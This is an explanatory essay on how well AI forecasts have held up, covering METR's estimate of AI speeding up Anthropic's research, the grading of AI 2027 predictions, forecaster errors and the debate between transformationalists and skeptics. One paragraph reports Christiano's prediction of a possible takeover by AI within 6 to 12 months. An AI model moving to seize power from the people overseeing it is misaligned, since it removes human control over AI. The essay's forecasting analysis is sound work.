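METR was much less certain than some people who reacted to its report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If progress were 1.3 times as fast and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would be speeding up progress only about 1.2 times. The speed-up may be overstated because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also said that its figure could be too low if AI took over more research.

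Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that removing it makes the work harder to verify, but says that publishing the details could help other companies speed up. The report is important evidence, but one company's partly secret data gives only limited support for changing a forecast by several years.

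In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent and says people should have made a large part of this change months earlier. He also reports that Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, Christiano's earlier prediction that world output would first double over four years would almost certainly be wrong.

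### How earlier forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress was moving at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The group raised this to about 75 percent in July and to a range of 70 to 90 percent in August. Some of the predictions were:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
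|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

The overall grade depends on which measures the group includes and how it combines them. For example, the length of programming task that AI could do was growing at 1.04 times the pace in one version of the forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. The blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65 percent mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI's speed-up of software research was only 17 percent of what the group had predicted. In November,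 the AI Futures Project concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. If METR is right, the measure that was furthest behind the scenario in February is now ahead of it.

A detailed scenario will probably get some things wrong. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the AI 2027 scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Twenty independent details that are each 90 percent likely have only a 12 percent chance of all being right. A few misses are therefore weak evidence against a scenario, but readers can learn more from them than from a forecast too vague to grade.

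Panels of forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

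The errors have gone in both directions, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters in a 2025 survey expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the actual score was 81 percent. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

Specialists have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports an earlier expectation that AI could handle programming tasks about four times as long as METR's if they were cheap and easy to check. The actual factor seems to be about 20. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, AI can handle only a third to a half of the length it can on METR's. A forecaster's estimate of how long a task AI can handle could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, depending on the tasks used.

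### What these results can test

These results are a good test of short-term forecasts about benchmarks, revenue and the speed of AI research. Forecasters who expected fast progress have generally predicted what AI can do more accurately, though not on every measure. This is some reason to trust them more about the next year or two of AI research.

But the results are much weaker evidence about whether society will change as fast, since a forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still misjudge how quickly hospitals will change. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to do very well on benchmarks, so high scores don't refute their view. A two-year record also can't settle whether people will still be better than AI at many jobs in 50 years, or whether the economy will enter a new growth mode later this century.

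Conditional forecasts are also hard to grade when their conditions aren't met. If governments paused AI development in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher might not arrive that year, and the AI Futures Project's forecast would be neither right nor wrong. The project calls for such a pause, so its forecast could not be graded if governments took its advice. A partial slowdown would be even harder to judge, because people would disagree about whether it was large enough to matter.

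### Can data settle the dispute?

Fisher and Severini probably wouldn't expect better track records to end the disagreement. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. They think science can't settle the three questions that divide the camps, which concern non-biological intelligence, the time span of predictions and the shape of progress.

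Surveys of experts don't settle the matter either, partly because of who answers them. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used polls to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and people who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to answer. An estimate from such a survey can look authoritative while reflecting one group's reading of history.

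But their three questions are easier to test than they suggest. We can find out whether a company has replaced its researchers with a machine without knowing whether the machine is truly intelligent. We can also compare how well people predict one, five and ten years ahead.

Evidence can help answer even the question of what shape progress takes. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the growth of internet use. He expected use to stabilise at about 72 percent of people, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent and still rising.

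Modis has also long argued with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about whether technology as a whole follows such a curve or keeps accelerating. Kurzweil says they mainly disagree about when the curves will level off. Data can eventually settle that, but perhaps too late to help anyone who has to decide now.

Fisher and Severini are more convincing when they point out that forecasts can affect what happens. Companies and governments that believe general AI is inevitable have a reason to race to build it, which can make it arrive sooner. A frightening forecast could also persuade them to slow down. We can't predict from past trends alone how people will respond to the next forecast.

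Even so, some evidence could narrow the dispute within a few years. METR or another group could repeat the Anthropic study at other companies and publish more of the data. If the speed-up disappeared, or didn't grow as AI took over more of the research, the case for expecting a superhuman AI researcher soon would be much weaker. If AI companies stopped needing human researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why the rest of the economy would still take decades to change. Researchers could test their explanation by measuring how long employers take to hand a job over to AI once it can do the job reliably, and comparing that delay with the 20 years that personal computers took.
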